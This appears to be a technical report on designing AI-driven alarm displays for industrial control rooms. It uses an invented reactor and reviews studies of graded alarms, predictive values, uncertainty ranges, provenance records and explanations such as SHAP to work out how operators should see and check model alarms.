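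If the model stops working, *h* falls to zero. A watchful operator still catches 60% of failures early, but one who has stopped watching catches none and has only the 85°C alarm, which leaves 2 minutes to notice, check and decide. The better the model, the less the operator's own checking adds on an ordinary day, so it becomes easier to give up, and the harm from giving it up appears only when the model fails.

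Automatic control can also hide a fault. If deposits slowly build up in the cooling jacket, the controller opens the water valve wider to compensate, and the reactor temperature stays normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge calls this camouflage. She recommends monitoring the variables for unusual movements and argues that "automatic systems should fail obviously" instead of getting gradually worse.

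A long run of correct alarms creates a similar danger when the first false one arrives, because the operator has had little reason to practise checking alarms. Explanations don't necessarily help, since they can raise people's trust without making them more accurate, as the next sections discuss. The section on recommending an action covers experiments with AI recommendations in a simulated plant.

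Bainbridge thinks it would be a mistake to add artificial failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. She recommends practice on a simulator, where operators can experience rare events without learning to doubt the real alarm. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

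### What to show while the system is silent

An empty alarm list looks the same whether the cooling is sound, the model has missed a failure, or the software crashed an hour ago. Explaining alarms well doesn't help the operator tell these apart, because the explanation appears only when an alarm does. When there is no alarm, the display should still show which hazards the model covers, whether it is running, and whether the plant is within the conditions covered by its training data. This recommendation rests on Bainbridge's argument and the arithmetic below, and would need testing with operators.

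*Coverage.* The display should list the events the model can warn of, such as loss of cooling, and the important ones it cannot, such as a contaminated feed, so that the operator knows which hazards still depend on fixed-limit alarms and their own checks. Without this list, the name "reactor monitor" might suggest that the model covers everything that can go wrong with the reactor.

To show that the model is running, the display should give the time of its last completed calculation and indicate whether all its sensors are sending fresh data. A clock on the screen is not enough, because it can keep running while the model reads a frozen flow value. Engineers can also replay a recorded failure through a copy of the model, marking the output as a test, to confirm that it still produces an alarm.

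This deserves as much attention as the model's accuracy. If the model is out of action for a share *u* of the time and nobody notices, the share of failures that pass without an AI alarm is:

*u* + (1 − *u*) × (1 − *h*)

A model with a hit rate of 0.95 and no downtime misses 5% of cooling failures. If it is also down 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year, and nobody notices, nearly 10% of failures occur without an alarm. The unnoticed downtime does about as much harm as the model's ordinary misses, and more if the model tends to fail during upsets, when the cooling is also more likely to fail.

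With or without an alarm, the display should show whether the training data covered the current product, feed rate and operating state, since these can be unfamiliar even when every sensor is working. The engineers should also check combinations of readings, because the training data may include high feed rates and low water flows but not both together.

An operator will soon stop looking at a status light that stays green for years. Requiring hourly log entries won't solve this, since, as Bainbridge observes, people can copy down readings without noticing what they are. The system should notify the operator when the status changes and display what to do until it changes back.

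The reactor operator might be told to watch the cooling trend. Early signs appear 12 minutes before shutdown, and the operator must act within 9 minutes of their appearance. Each check takes 1 minute, so checks must start no more than 8 minutes apart. This takes an eighth of the operator's time, and few people could keep it up for a whole shift.

A temporary fixed-limit alarm is more dependable. Engineers can prepare one at 80°C that switches on whenever the model is unavailable. If the temperature rises by 2°C a minute, this alarm gives 7.5 minutes' warning. The load reduction needs 3 minutes to take effect, so the operator has 4.5 minutes to notice, check and decide, instead of the 2 minutes that the 85°C alarm leaves. With the temporary alarm in place, the loss of the model can trigger an alert. Without it, the operator has to start checking within minutes, so the loss of the model should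 trigger an alarm.

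## Showing how uncertain the alarm is

When the reactor's AI alarm sounds, the operator has to judge how likely the alarm is to be real and how soon the reactor will shut down. A model can estimate both, and engineers can check whether its training data covered the current conditions. The designer can show this uncertainty on the screen in five main forms.

| Form | Example at the reactor | What the operator learns | What it leaves out |
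|---|---|---|---|
| Graded alarm | Red or yellow instead of one colour | Roughly how likely the failure is | Differences between alarms of the same colour |
| Number | "About 3 in 4 of these alarms are real" | How likely the failure is | How well anyone knows the number |
| Words | "Cooling is probably failing" | A vague idea of how likely it is | What "probably" means |
| Time range | "Shutdown in 9 to 16 minutes" | How soon, if the failure is real | Whether the failure is real |
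| Flag for unfamiliar conditions | "Product not in training data" | That the model's other figures may not apply | How likely the failure is |

A time range cannot replace the probability that an alarm is correct, because alarms with a narrow forecast, such as 11 to 13 minutes, can still be false nine times in ten.

### Noise in the process and ignorance in the model

Some of the uncertainty comes from the plant. The flow reading jitters, and two failures that start alike can develop at different speeds. Researchers call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, and more training data of the same kind does not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. If the reactor starts making a product that was missing from the training data, the model has to extrapolate, and data on that product would reduce the uncertainty.

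The operator should respond differently to each. If the readings are noisy, another minute of them may settle the question. If the model wasn't trained on data from the product, the same model will still be interpreting any new readings, so the operator needs evidence that does not depend on it, such as the balance of heat produced and heat removed. A single percentage doesn't show which problem the operator faces. A model may output 50% because half of all such cases turn out to be failures, or because its training data included no such case.

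*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system meant to warn control-room operators about a hydrogen leak while a ship takes on fuel. Seven neural networks, which began training from different random settings, estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. If their estimates disagree, the result is suspect. A second model then forecasts how the gas will spread and gives a range that covers both noise in the data and uncertainty in the model. The range is wider where training data were scarce.

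However, agreement among the networks is only weak evidence that they are right, because networks trained on the same few examples can all make the same mistake. They severely underestimated the largest leaks, which were rare in the training data.

### Alarms with more than two levels

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal whether the evidence barely passes the threshold or far exceeds it. In *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed an alarm with several thresholds and a different signal for each level of probability. Clark and Bustamante report in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (2008) that people in the 1988 study did better on both their main and secondary tasks with this kind of alarm, and that it did not require more attention.

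Clark and Bustamante tested the idea on 40 students, who flew a simple flight simulation and chose which engine alarms to acknowledge. When 10% of the alarms were true, a likelihood alarm raised the students' accuracy score from 0.51 to 0.77. A score of 0.5 appears to mean that they acknowledged true and false alarms equally often. When 90% were true, the score was 0.50 with either kind of alarm, because the students acknowledged nearly all of them. The reactor's positive predictive value (PPV) of 8% is close to the 10% condition, where the likelihood alarm helped. But the experiment measured only which alarms the students acknowledged, not whether they then responded correctly.

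The most useful experiment for a control room also involved students. In 2014, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 master's students a simplified version of chemical plant work (*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*). The students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, about six a minute. After each alarm, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information. They first practised on 100 containers with feedback on their mistakes, and then learned the true PPVs.

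Each student worked with one of three alarm systems. The systems were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones and had the same lowest threshold, so each raised 68 alarms per 100 containers. They differed only in how they divided those alarms into levels. The names below count the green "ok" signal as a level.

| System | Signal | PPV | Alarms raised | Alarms answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
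| Two-level | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three-level | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four-level | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Students with the two-level alarm ignored nearly half of the alarms, another instance of the cry-wolf effect. With the graded alarms, students answered every red signal and ignored most of the yellow ones. They made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four, because both graded alarms reduced needless repairs. The systems did not differ significantly in how many faulty containers students failed to repair or in how well students performed on the ordering task.

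The PPVs help explain why misses did not fall. In the three-level system, about 14 of the 29 real faults that raised an alarm came with a red signal and 15 with a yellow one. The students caught the red ones but answered fewer than a quarter of the yellow signals. If they chose among the yellow signals at random, they missed about 12 of the 29 faults, compared with 13 in the two-level group. By the same estimate, the four-level group missed about 9. An experiment with about 15 people per group could easily fail to detect that difference.

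Ignoring the yellow signals was also the sensible choice under the experiment's rules. Students lost 2 points for each needless repair and each missed fault, so the action threshold was 50%. At the reactor the threshold is about 2%, so an operator who ignored alarms with a PPV of 29% would cause the plant large losses.

Wiczorek and colleagues offer another explanation for the success of the four-level alarm. The students may have reduced its four levels to two, treating red and amber as an alarm and yellow as if it were green. The improvement would then come from a stricter threshold, and a two-level alarm set at that threshold should do as well. The PPVs imply that such an alarm would sound 34 times per 100 containers and be correct 23 times, a PPV of 68%. It would also miss about 7 of the 30 faulty containers. Wiczorek and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a stricter threshold can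 leave the total number of misses unchanged, because people respond to more of the remaining alarms. A plant should therefore compare a graded alarm with a stricter two-level alarm as well as with the oversensitive one it already has.

People do seem to use the red and yellow signals similarly across studies. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, had used the same task and the same PPVs for their two-level and three-level alarms. Their participants answered 99% of red signals, 31% of yellow ones, and about 70% of the alarms from the two-level system. In that study, the three-level alarm also improved performance on the ordering task. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest this was because the two-level group in that study answered more alarms than the two-level group in their own, and so had more time to save.

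### When extra levels get in the way

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether the best kind of alarm depends on how reliable the system is. Participants looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of baggage, as screeners do at subway stations. A two-level alarm displayed "Danger" or "Safe", and a graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain judgements. The system's judgements were correct 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

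With the two-level alarm, participants did better as the system became more reliable. With the graded alarm, they did best at 80% reliability and worst at 90%, where their ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones (*d′*) averaged 1.87. The system alone scored 2.56, so they would have done better by following the system every time. Zhou suggests that the extra messages add little when the system is nearly always right, and create confusion and more chances for error.

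Zhou concludes that a graded alarm suits a less reliable system and a two-level alarm suits a more reliable one. The results support only the second claim, because the two-level alarm was significantly better at 90% reliability but the graded alarm was not significantly better at 70% or 80%. The analysis also covers only 18 graduate students, six at each reliability level, so one or two unusual people could have shifted a group's average. In addition, 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item, far more than at a real checkpoint. The reactor's original model is right in 99.5% of hours, but its alarms are mostly false, so Zhou's 90% result is no reason to reject a graded alarm there.

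### Which number to show

A vendor usually knows a model's hit rate and may want to print it on the alarm. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested how well people use that figure. Students kept a drifting circle centred on one screen and looked for people in drone photographs on another, with help from an imperfect automatic detector. They could see only one screen at a time. A text message gave each group a different description of the detector:

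- the overall share of its judgements that were correct;
- its PPV and its negative predictive value (NPV);
- its hit rate and its *correct rejection rate*, the share of harmless cases in which it stayed silent.

Du and colleagues analysed results from 60 students, each of whom used a weaker and a stronger detector. Students who knew the hit and correct rejection rates had the lowest combined scores on the two tasks. The groups differed most clearly when the weaker detector was silent. Its silence was correct 92% of the time (its NPV), so checking the photographs was rarely worthwhile. Students who knew the predictive values trusted its silence without checking 84% of the time, compared with 47% for those who knew the overall success rate and 38% for those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates.

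Du and colleagues explain that people can act on a predictive value directly, but have to combine a hit rate with the base rate, which is hard to do in their heads. The students also had to estimate the base rate themselves. An operator who sees the reactor model's 95% hit rate could mistake it for the PPV, which is 8%.

Judging by their combined scores, these students did about as well with the overall success rate as with the predictive values. But threats appeared in 30% of the experiment's trials. For an event as rare as the one at the reactor, the overall success rate would mislead the operator. The designer should show the PPV when the alarm sounds, and show the NPV only on the status display while the alarm is silent.

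The experiment provides less support for showing the positive predictive value (PPV) than for showing the negative predictive value (NPV). The kind of figure students were given made no significant difference to how often they accepted an alarm without checking, or to how accurately they detected threats. Most checked more often than they needed to, and some said the tracking task bored them.

Where the number appears may matter too. Du and colleagues cite an experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) in which people made more appropriate use of a system for identifying soldiers when the display combined the likelihood with the identification than when it showed them separately. This suggests putting the PPV in the alarm message rather than in a separate panel. But Du and colleagues also cite work by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), in which rings showing the likelihood of a target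 did not help people pick out targets on a simulated sonar.

Operators may find "about 3 in 4 of these alarms are real" easier to use than "75%". Du and colleagues note that people reason more accurately with such counts, known as natural frequencies, but their own experiment used percentages. A calculated count should not be worded as if it had been observed at the plant. "3 of the last 4 alarms were real" describes the plant's records, which need separate treatment.

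### Why words need a number

With words, the operator doesn't have to read figures, but the same words can indicate different probabilities in different systems. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, a red signal came with the message that the molecular weight was "too high". This message was correct 88% of the time in the graded systems but only 43% of the time in the two-level system. The message "probably too high" was correct half the time.

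Zhou's settings had the same problem. The instructions described "Danger" as a confident judgement, but its PPV ranged from 50% for the two-level alarm at 70% reliability to 89% for the graded alarm at 90%. "Safe" was also meant to express confidence, but in the graded system at 70% reliability, 2 of every 23 bags with that label held a forbidden item.

If a control room has AI alarms from several vendors, "probable" could easily mean different things in different alarms. The plant can prevent this by setting one range for each probability word and requiring every vendor to use it. If the alarm message also gives the approximate frequency, operators don't have to remember the range.

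### How an uncalibrated number misleads

In the earlier reactor example, showing no number would be better than showing the raw score of 90% when the corrected probability is about 0.4%. An operator who trusted the 90% would reduce the load without checking, which would lose the plant about £16,000 per alarm on average. If the operator checked the heat trend first and reduced the load only if the trend confirmed the failure, the plant would gain about £1,900 per alarm.

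After a few months, operators will probably notice that most "90%" alarms are false and stop reading the number. If engineers later calibrate the model, operators may still ignore the number, even though it is now accurate.

A graded alarm can go wrong in the same way, and the fault is harder to see. If an engineer sets the red level at a raw score of 0.9, most red alarms may be false, but the screen shows no figure that anyone could compare with the record. The engineer should set each level by its PPV on plant data and then check that the PPV holds in service.

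### A range for the time left

The reactor alarm can give a range, such as "shutdown in 9 to 16 minutes", instead of a single forecast of 12 minutes. If engineers build it as a 90% range with equal tails, about one in 20 real failures will lead to shutdown in less than 9 minutes. To be safe, the operator should start the load reduction by minute 6, which leaves time to look at a trend but not to wait for the field check.

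Since the time budget depends on the early end of the range, the clearest display might be a countdown to the latest safe moment to act, with the full range in smaller type.

A range is useful only if it is reasonably narrow and does not understate the uncertainty, and the hydrogen system shows how hard it is to achieve both. Flehmig and colleagues compared two versions of the forecast. One gave narrow 95% ranges that frequently missed the measured concentration when the leak was large. They chose the other version, which gave wider ranges. In four test leaks held back from training, its 95% range contained 99% of the measurements and its 50% range contained 88%. They accept ranges that are too wide because an operator who sees a narrow but wrong range will trust the model when it is unreliable.

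But the chosen 95% range was on average 12.8 percentage points of hydrogen concentration wide, and hydrogen becomes flammable at 4%. A range that wide can easily span that limit, leaving the operator unsure whether the hydrogen will become flammable. The ranges may be narrower near the limit, since the average includes many readings well above it.

The range also seems to leave out the error in the networks' estimate of the leak rate. The forecasting model apparently received the true leak rate in the test, but in use it would receive the estimate. Using the estimate raised the average forecast error from about 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points. A designer should therefore test the range on the complete system, with every estimate that feeds into it.

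The reactor has too few real failures for such a test. Even if each failure has exactly the intended 5% chance of arriving before the range begins, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of the 20 failures in five years will. A record with no early failures is therefore weak evidence that the range is accurate. As with calibration, engineers will also need simulated failures and records from similar units.

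### Flagging unfamiliar conditions

If the status display shows that the model is working outside its training data, any alarm the model raises should carry the same warning. For the hydrogen system, Flehmig and colleagues propose a component that detects unfamiliar inputs, and they recommend manual supervision for leaks above 1 gram a second, where they had little data. They have not yet built the component, so its own rates of false alarms and misses are unknown.

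When the flag is on, the display should hide the probability and the time range. Otherwise, the operator may see a red alarm showing "3 in 4" beside a note that the model wasn't trained on this product, and have to decide which to believe.

The flag also needs its own response. Flehmig and colleagues advise operators to act conservatively when uncertainty is high, and to trigger a safety barrier rather than wait. This is reasonable for a hydrogen leak, because slowing the fuelling or turning on ventilation causes little disruption, and an independent system still shuts everything down if the gas reaches the flammable limit. However, they report no test with operators, so nobody knows whether people would follow the advice or how often it would make them act needlessly.

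At the reactor, each needless load reduction costs £20,000. If a new product set off 20 false alarms in its first week, reducing the load every time would cost £400,000, and the operators would soon stop doing it. Checking the heat trend first would avoid about 90% of that cost. A sensible rule for a flagged alarm is to check the trend if there is time, and to reduce the load if the trend is unclear or there is too little time to check it.

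### The reactor alarm in three levels

A separate level is worth having only if it asks the operator to do something different. The costs in the earlier calculations give two dividing lines for the reactor. Checking the heat trend clears 90% of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5% of real failures. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, acting at once is better than checking first when:

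*p* × 0.05 × £1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × 0.9 × £20,000

This holds when *p* is above about 26%. Below that, checking first and acting only on a confirmed failure is better than doing nothing when:

*p* × 0.95 × £1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × 0.1 × £20,000

This holds when *p* is above about 0.2%. The reactor therefore needs a red alarm for acting, a yellow alarm for checking, and no alarm otherwise. The table splits the original model's 48 alarms a year into red and yellow, using invented counts.

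| Level | Real failures a year | False alarms a year | Chance that cooling is failing | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 1 | PPV 75%, or 3 in 4 | Reduce the load at once, then send a colleague to find the cause |
| Yellow | 0.8 | 42.8 | PPV 1.8%, or about 1 in 50 | Look at the heat trend, and reduce the load if it confirms the failure |
| Silent | 0.2 | – | About 0.002% | Continue normal work, with the 85°C alarm as backup |

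Acting on all 48 alarms without checking would save the plant about £2.9 million a year, and checking all of them first would save about £3.5 million. Using the three levels would save about £3.65 million, because the operator would no longer risk dismissing the most likely failures after seeing a reassuring trend.

That gain depends on operators checking the yellow alarms. If they ignore them, as many of the students did, the saving falls to just under £3 million, well below that from a single-level alarm that operators always check. This is a real risk, since the students ignored nearly all signals with a PPV of 18%, and the reactor's yellow alarms have a PPV of 1.8%. However, the students could only repair the container or leave it, while the reactor operator can spend a minute on a check. The display can make this easier by opening the heat trend with each yellow alarm. The plant should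 also record how often operators look at the trend. If they rarely do, a stricter threshold or a better model will help more than another colour.

If cooling fails 2 to 8 times a year instead of 4, the PPV of a red alarm ranges from 60% to 86%, and that of a yellow alarm from 0.9% to 3.6%. The right response to each alarm is the same across these ranges, so the message can lead with the response and give the frequency as a round figure.

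If a yellow alarm turns red while the operator is working, it should sound again, because the instruction has changed from checking to acting. The countdown should continue from where it was. To stop the colour from flickering, the alarm should return to yellow only after the probability has fallen clearly below the red threshold. When a yellow alarm has less than 4 minutes left, the operator has no time to check, and reducing the load without checking costs about as much as it saves. The rationalization team should decide in advance what the operator does in that case, and the message should change to show that instruction.

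## Showing where the alarm came from and why it was raised

The reactor's yellow alarms are useful only if the operator looks at the heat trend before deciding. In laboratory experiments, people who could check doubtful alarms usually did so instead of ignoring them, unless they were busy. But a check doesn't help if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the alarm, so the operator needs to know which data triggered the alarm. Designers often add an explanation of the model's output. Explanations tend to make people trust a system more, but the evidence that they improve decisions is mixed.

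### What people do when they can check an alarm

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 students in the same simulated chemical plant that Wiczorek and colleagues used to test graded alarms. After the same kind of practice, the students again judged containers with the help of an alarm system while ordering chemicals. The system's hit rate was always 80% and its false alarm rate 40%. Only the share of faulty containers changed, from 5% to 81%, which raised the positive predictive value (PPV) from 10% to 90%. The students gained 2 points for each correct decision about a container and lost 2 for each wrong one.

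| Experiment | Students | Time for one check | Other tasks | Usual response to alarms with a PPV of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | 1 | Ignore |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | 1 | Check |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | 1 | Check |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | 2 | Ignore |

In experiment 1, 35 students received alarms with a PPV of 50% or less. Of these students, 16 ignored more than 90% of those alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all. Ignoring alarms with a PPV below 50% was again the sensible choice under the scoring.

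In experiment 2, students could check an alarm by opening a heat image of the container, which always showed its true condition. The 32 students with a PPV of 10% or 30% checked nearly all their alarms. In the second half of the test, only two of them ignored more than half of the alarms, and none ignored more than 90%. Students with a PPV of 90% often acted without checking, so they made the right decision on only 87% of alarms, compared with 98% for students with a PPV of 10%.

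Checking took time from the other task. With a PPV of 50% or less, students completed about 61 orders in each half of the test, compared with 75 in experiment 1. By the experiment's scoring, some checked too much. At a PPV of 10%, checking an alarm instead of ignoring it gained 0.4 points on average, while 8 seconds of work on the orders would have earned about 1.1 points, judging by the pace in experiment 1. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students may have seen a miss as worse than a false alarm because they imagined running a chemical plant. This caution would be an advantage at the reactor, where a missed failure costs 50 times as much as a needless load reduction.

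Experiment 3 nearly doubled the length of the check, which made students check slightly less often but did not change the overall pattern. Experiment 4 added a third task, which had a larger effect. With a PPV of 10%, students again ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90%. With a PPV of 70%, they mostly acted without checking. They also trusted silence more. When 93% of silences were correct, they checked about 9% of them, compared with about 40% in experiment 2.

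These results suggest that shortening the check will not be enough to keep an overloaded operator from ignoring a doubtful alarm. The plant also has to reduce the operator's other work, for instance by cutting nuisance alarms. A short check still matters at the reactor because of the 12-minute limit, whereas the students had five seconds to begin a check but could then take as long as they liked.

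For alarms that operators cannot check, Manzey and colleagues make two recommendations. If a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm, they recommend instructing operators to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots already do for collision warnings. If more than half of the alarms are right, they would automate the response, since people respond to nearly all such alarms anyway. Automation goes too far for many plants, because an automatic shutdown or load reduction can upset other units. In the experiment, a participant who responded needlessly only made one click and lost 2 points.

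The students also handled one alarm at a time, and the check they used was always right. Manzey and colleagues do not establish how reliable a check must be before people will use it this way.

### A provenance record for the reactor alarm

Checks in a real plant can be wrong, and the operator can choose a good one only by knowing which instruments the alarm depends on. The provenance record includes this information, but most of the record is useful only to engineers who investigate the alarm later. The operator should therefore see a short version, with more detail only when something is wrong. The entries below are proposed for the invented reactor.

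| Item | What the operator sees at once | What the system keeps for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and their health | "Main evidence: cooling water flow. All 9 sensors healthy" | Each sensor's code, reading, self-test result and last calibration |
| Age of the data | Nothing if readings are current, otherwise "Readings 2 minutes old" | Time of each reading, of the calculation and of the alarm |
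| Missing or substituted values | "Water flow missing since 14:02, last good value in use" | The raw signal, the substitute and the method that produced it |
| Model version | Nothing, or "New model since Monday" until engineers have checked its PPV | Version, training data, alarm thresholds and last calibration |
| Conditions covered in training | "Product and feed rate in training data", or the flag for unfamiliar conditions | Ranges and combinations of product, feed rate and water flow |

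Dix, Koltermann and colleagues interviewed five working operators at the Boxberg power station in Germany about a dashboard that explains anomalies (*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*). One suggestion was to translate sensor codes into plain text, because an inexperienced field operator cannot read the codes at a glance. The operators also said that their usual screens don't show each sensor's limits, so comparing a reading with its normal value takes several manual steps. The reactor message should therefore use the words "cooling water flow" and give the reading with its normal range.

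When the data is old, the operator has less time than the model forecasts. If the model forecasts shutdown in 12 minutes from readings that are already 2 minutes old, the operator has 10 minutes, which is too short for the field check. The countdown should therefore start from the time of the readings.

Software often fills a gap in the data with the last good reading. If the flow signal drops out just before the pump fails, the model keeps receiving a normal flow reading and may raise the alarm late or not at all. A filled gap can look like a steady reading on a trend graph, so the display should mark that part of the line as an estimate.

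*Model version.* After an update, an operator's experience with the old model may no longer apply, although the version number itself means little to them. Engineers need the number so that they can rerun the calculation with the same version and exactly the same inputs to find out why the alarm sounded. The system should save those inputs with the alarm, because plant archives often keep only a thinned-out copy of the data.

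The training coverage entry should describe operating conditions in terms an operator would use. For example, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, trained a detector for PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University, on 47 complete power cycles of about an hour and a half each. They also collected data from 24 emergency shutdowns at various power levels. An operator could compare what the reactor is doing now with that description, but not with a statement such as "trained on 268,000 samples".

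Some tools let users ask for this information. VIPER, software described in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, answers nuclear plant staff's questions about a diagnosis, including its confidence level and the kind of data it is based on. That suits a maintenance planner, but an operator with 12 minutes left should not have to work out what to ask.

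### When the alarm and the check share a fault

The heat trend is calculated from the water's flow and temperature rise, so a drifting flow sensor can cause a false alarm and also make the trend appear to confirm it.

Bayes' rule shows how much such agreement is worth. Let *c*_R be the share of real failures that a check confirms, and *c*_F the share of false alarms that it wrongly confirms. When the check confirms the alarm:

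new odds that the alarm is real = old odds × (*c*_R ÷ *c*_F)

In the earlier examples, the heat trend was assumed to confirm 95% of real failures and 10% of false alarms, so a confirming trend multiplies the odds of a real failure by 9.5. But the trend confirms every false alarm caused by the flow sensor, so for those alarms the multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 1, or about 1, and the check barely changes the odds.

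The table shows the effect on the reactor's yellow alarms, of which 0.8 a year are real and 42.8 are false.

| Share of false alarms caused by the flow sensor | Chance of a real failure after the trend confirms it | Needless load reductions a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 4 |
| Half | 3% | 24 |
| All | 1.7% | 43 |

In the last row, the chance of a real failure is below the 2% action threshold, so an operator who checks every alarm and follows the rule would still lose the plant money.

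The remedy is a comparison that does not use the suspect instrument. If the water flow really falls by a third while the water carries away the same heat, its temperature rise must grow by half, for example from 8°C to 12°C. In a real failure the water usually carries away somewhat less heat, so the rise grows by less than that, but it still grows. If only the flow reading has fallen, the temperature rise stays at 8°C. The pump's motor current provides a second comparison. Together, the three readings separate the most likely causes:

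| Cause | Water flow reading | Temperature rise across the jacket | Motor current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the pump, strainer or valve | Falls | Grows | Changes |
| Flow sensor drifting low | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Deposits in the cooling jacket | Normal, or higher if the controller opens the valve | Shrinks | Normal, or slightly higher |

These patterns hold for the simple invented reactor. At a real plant, process engineers would have to work them out and test them on records or a simulator.

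Two instruments can also share a cable, a power supply or a network. Vasili and colleagues studied replay attacks, in which an intruder records normal signals and plays them back later to hide what is happening. In their scenario, the console keeps showing high power for 100 seconds while the reactor shuts down. In the most severe version, six signals that operators normally watch are false, including neutron counts, power and control rod positions, and an operator who compared them would find no contradiction. Only three other signals, which show whether each rod is moving, remain accurate. A damaged network could produce similar agreement without an intruder. Where this is a realistic danger, the independent check has to come from outside the network, such as from a colleague reading a gauge at the pump.

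An alarm can also seem to be confirmed by information from the model that raised it. The Boxberg dashboard plots each actual reading beside a "normal" line, and the operators mostly gave this comparison the highest rating. The model that raises the alarm also calculates the normal line. If its training data did not include the current product, the alarm and the line can both be wrong, and the gap between the reading and the line will seem to confirm the alarm. A normal range taken from past operation with the same product would be safer.

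Several abnormal sensor readings may amount to only one piece of evidence. Many anomaly detectors are *autoencoders*, models trained to reproduce normal readings, which flag possible trouble when the actual and reproduced readings differ greatly. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis, 2025) points out that a large error in one sensor can spread to the values the model calculates for others. One broken flow sensor could therefore make three readings look abnormal.

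### Four ways to explain an alarm

A check compares the alarm with the plant. An explanation describes how the model reached its output, which may help the operator choose a check. Shin and Lee, in *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, set a useful goal for explanations in nuclear plants, which is to let operators reach their own judgement even when the model is wrong. The four common kinds look like this for the reactor:

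| Kind of explanation | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Water flow accounts for 70% of the score" | Whether the flow or its sensor is at fault |
| Cause-and-effect diagram | Valve → water flow → heat removed → reactor temperature, with the first abnormal step in red | Causes that the diagram omits |
| Similar cases | "Most like 14 March, when a strainer blocked" | Whether the cause is the same this time |
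| "What would have to differ" | "No alarm if water flow were 12% higher" | Whether raising the flow would help the plant |

*Feature attribution* divides the model's output among its inputs. A popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory, which average how much each input changes the output over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the reactor model's anomaly score is 10 when water flow and motor current are both normal, 50 when only the flow is at its latest reading, 20 when only the motor current is, and 80 when both are. Adding the flow first raises the score by 40, and adding it second raises it by 60, so the flow's share is the average, 50. The motor current's share is the average of 10 and 30, which is 20. The two shares add up to 70, the full rise from 10 to 80.

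The calculation needs scores for combinations of readings that may never occur in the plant, such as a normal water flow with the motor current of a stopped pump. The model was not trained on such combinations, so its scores for them may be meaningless. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) addresses this by comparing the abnormal readings with similar normal states from the plant's own data. In its tests on two public data sets and records from a blast furnace, this method identified root causes more accurately.

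Different attribution methods can also give different explanations for the same alarm. Gravanis (2026) applied attribution methods to a model that detects faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The methods mostly picked out the same readings, but in some cases SHAP came closer to the root cause. An operator who saw only one method's result would not know that another method gave a different one, so engineers should compare methods on known faults before they choose one.

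Research at Purdue shows that alarms can be attributed to specific signals on real reactor data. One detector by Vasili and colleagues monitors four radiation sensors and identifies which are abnormal and when, even if their faults overlap. Their detector for replay attacks uses a version of SHAP that also covers time. It identified how many signals were false, and for how long, with at least 95% accuracy. That figure measures the detector's performance, not operators' decisions. PUR-1, Purdue's reactor, is also small, producing at most 10 kilowatts, and the replay detector used only nine signals chosen from more than 2,000. An operator can easily read a chart of nine signals' contributions, but not one of several hundred.

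Showing contributions can still help operators decide where to look. All five Boxberg operators rated the dashboard's chart of sensor contributions highest among the explanations, because it would help them direct a field operator to the right equipment. The chart doesn't have to be a complete diagnosis for this, since the field operator goes to the right place even if the sensor is at fault. A chart works better for this purpose than raw Shapley values, which *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) describes as hard for non-experts to interpret.

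*Cause-and-effect diagrams* add engineers' knowledge of how one part of the plant affects another. If the flow reading falls but nothing further along the chain changes, the operator can suspect the sensor, which a bar labelled "flow 70%" would not reveal. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports that a causal model traced problems to the correct cause in 94.3% of cases, compared with 67.8% for the best alternative, and took about 13 milliseconds. The tests used attacks in standard industrial data sets, so faults in a real plant may be harder to trace. The diagram must also contain the right links. If it omits the link between feed contamination and heat production, the display may direct attention to cooling when the feed is the problem.

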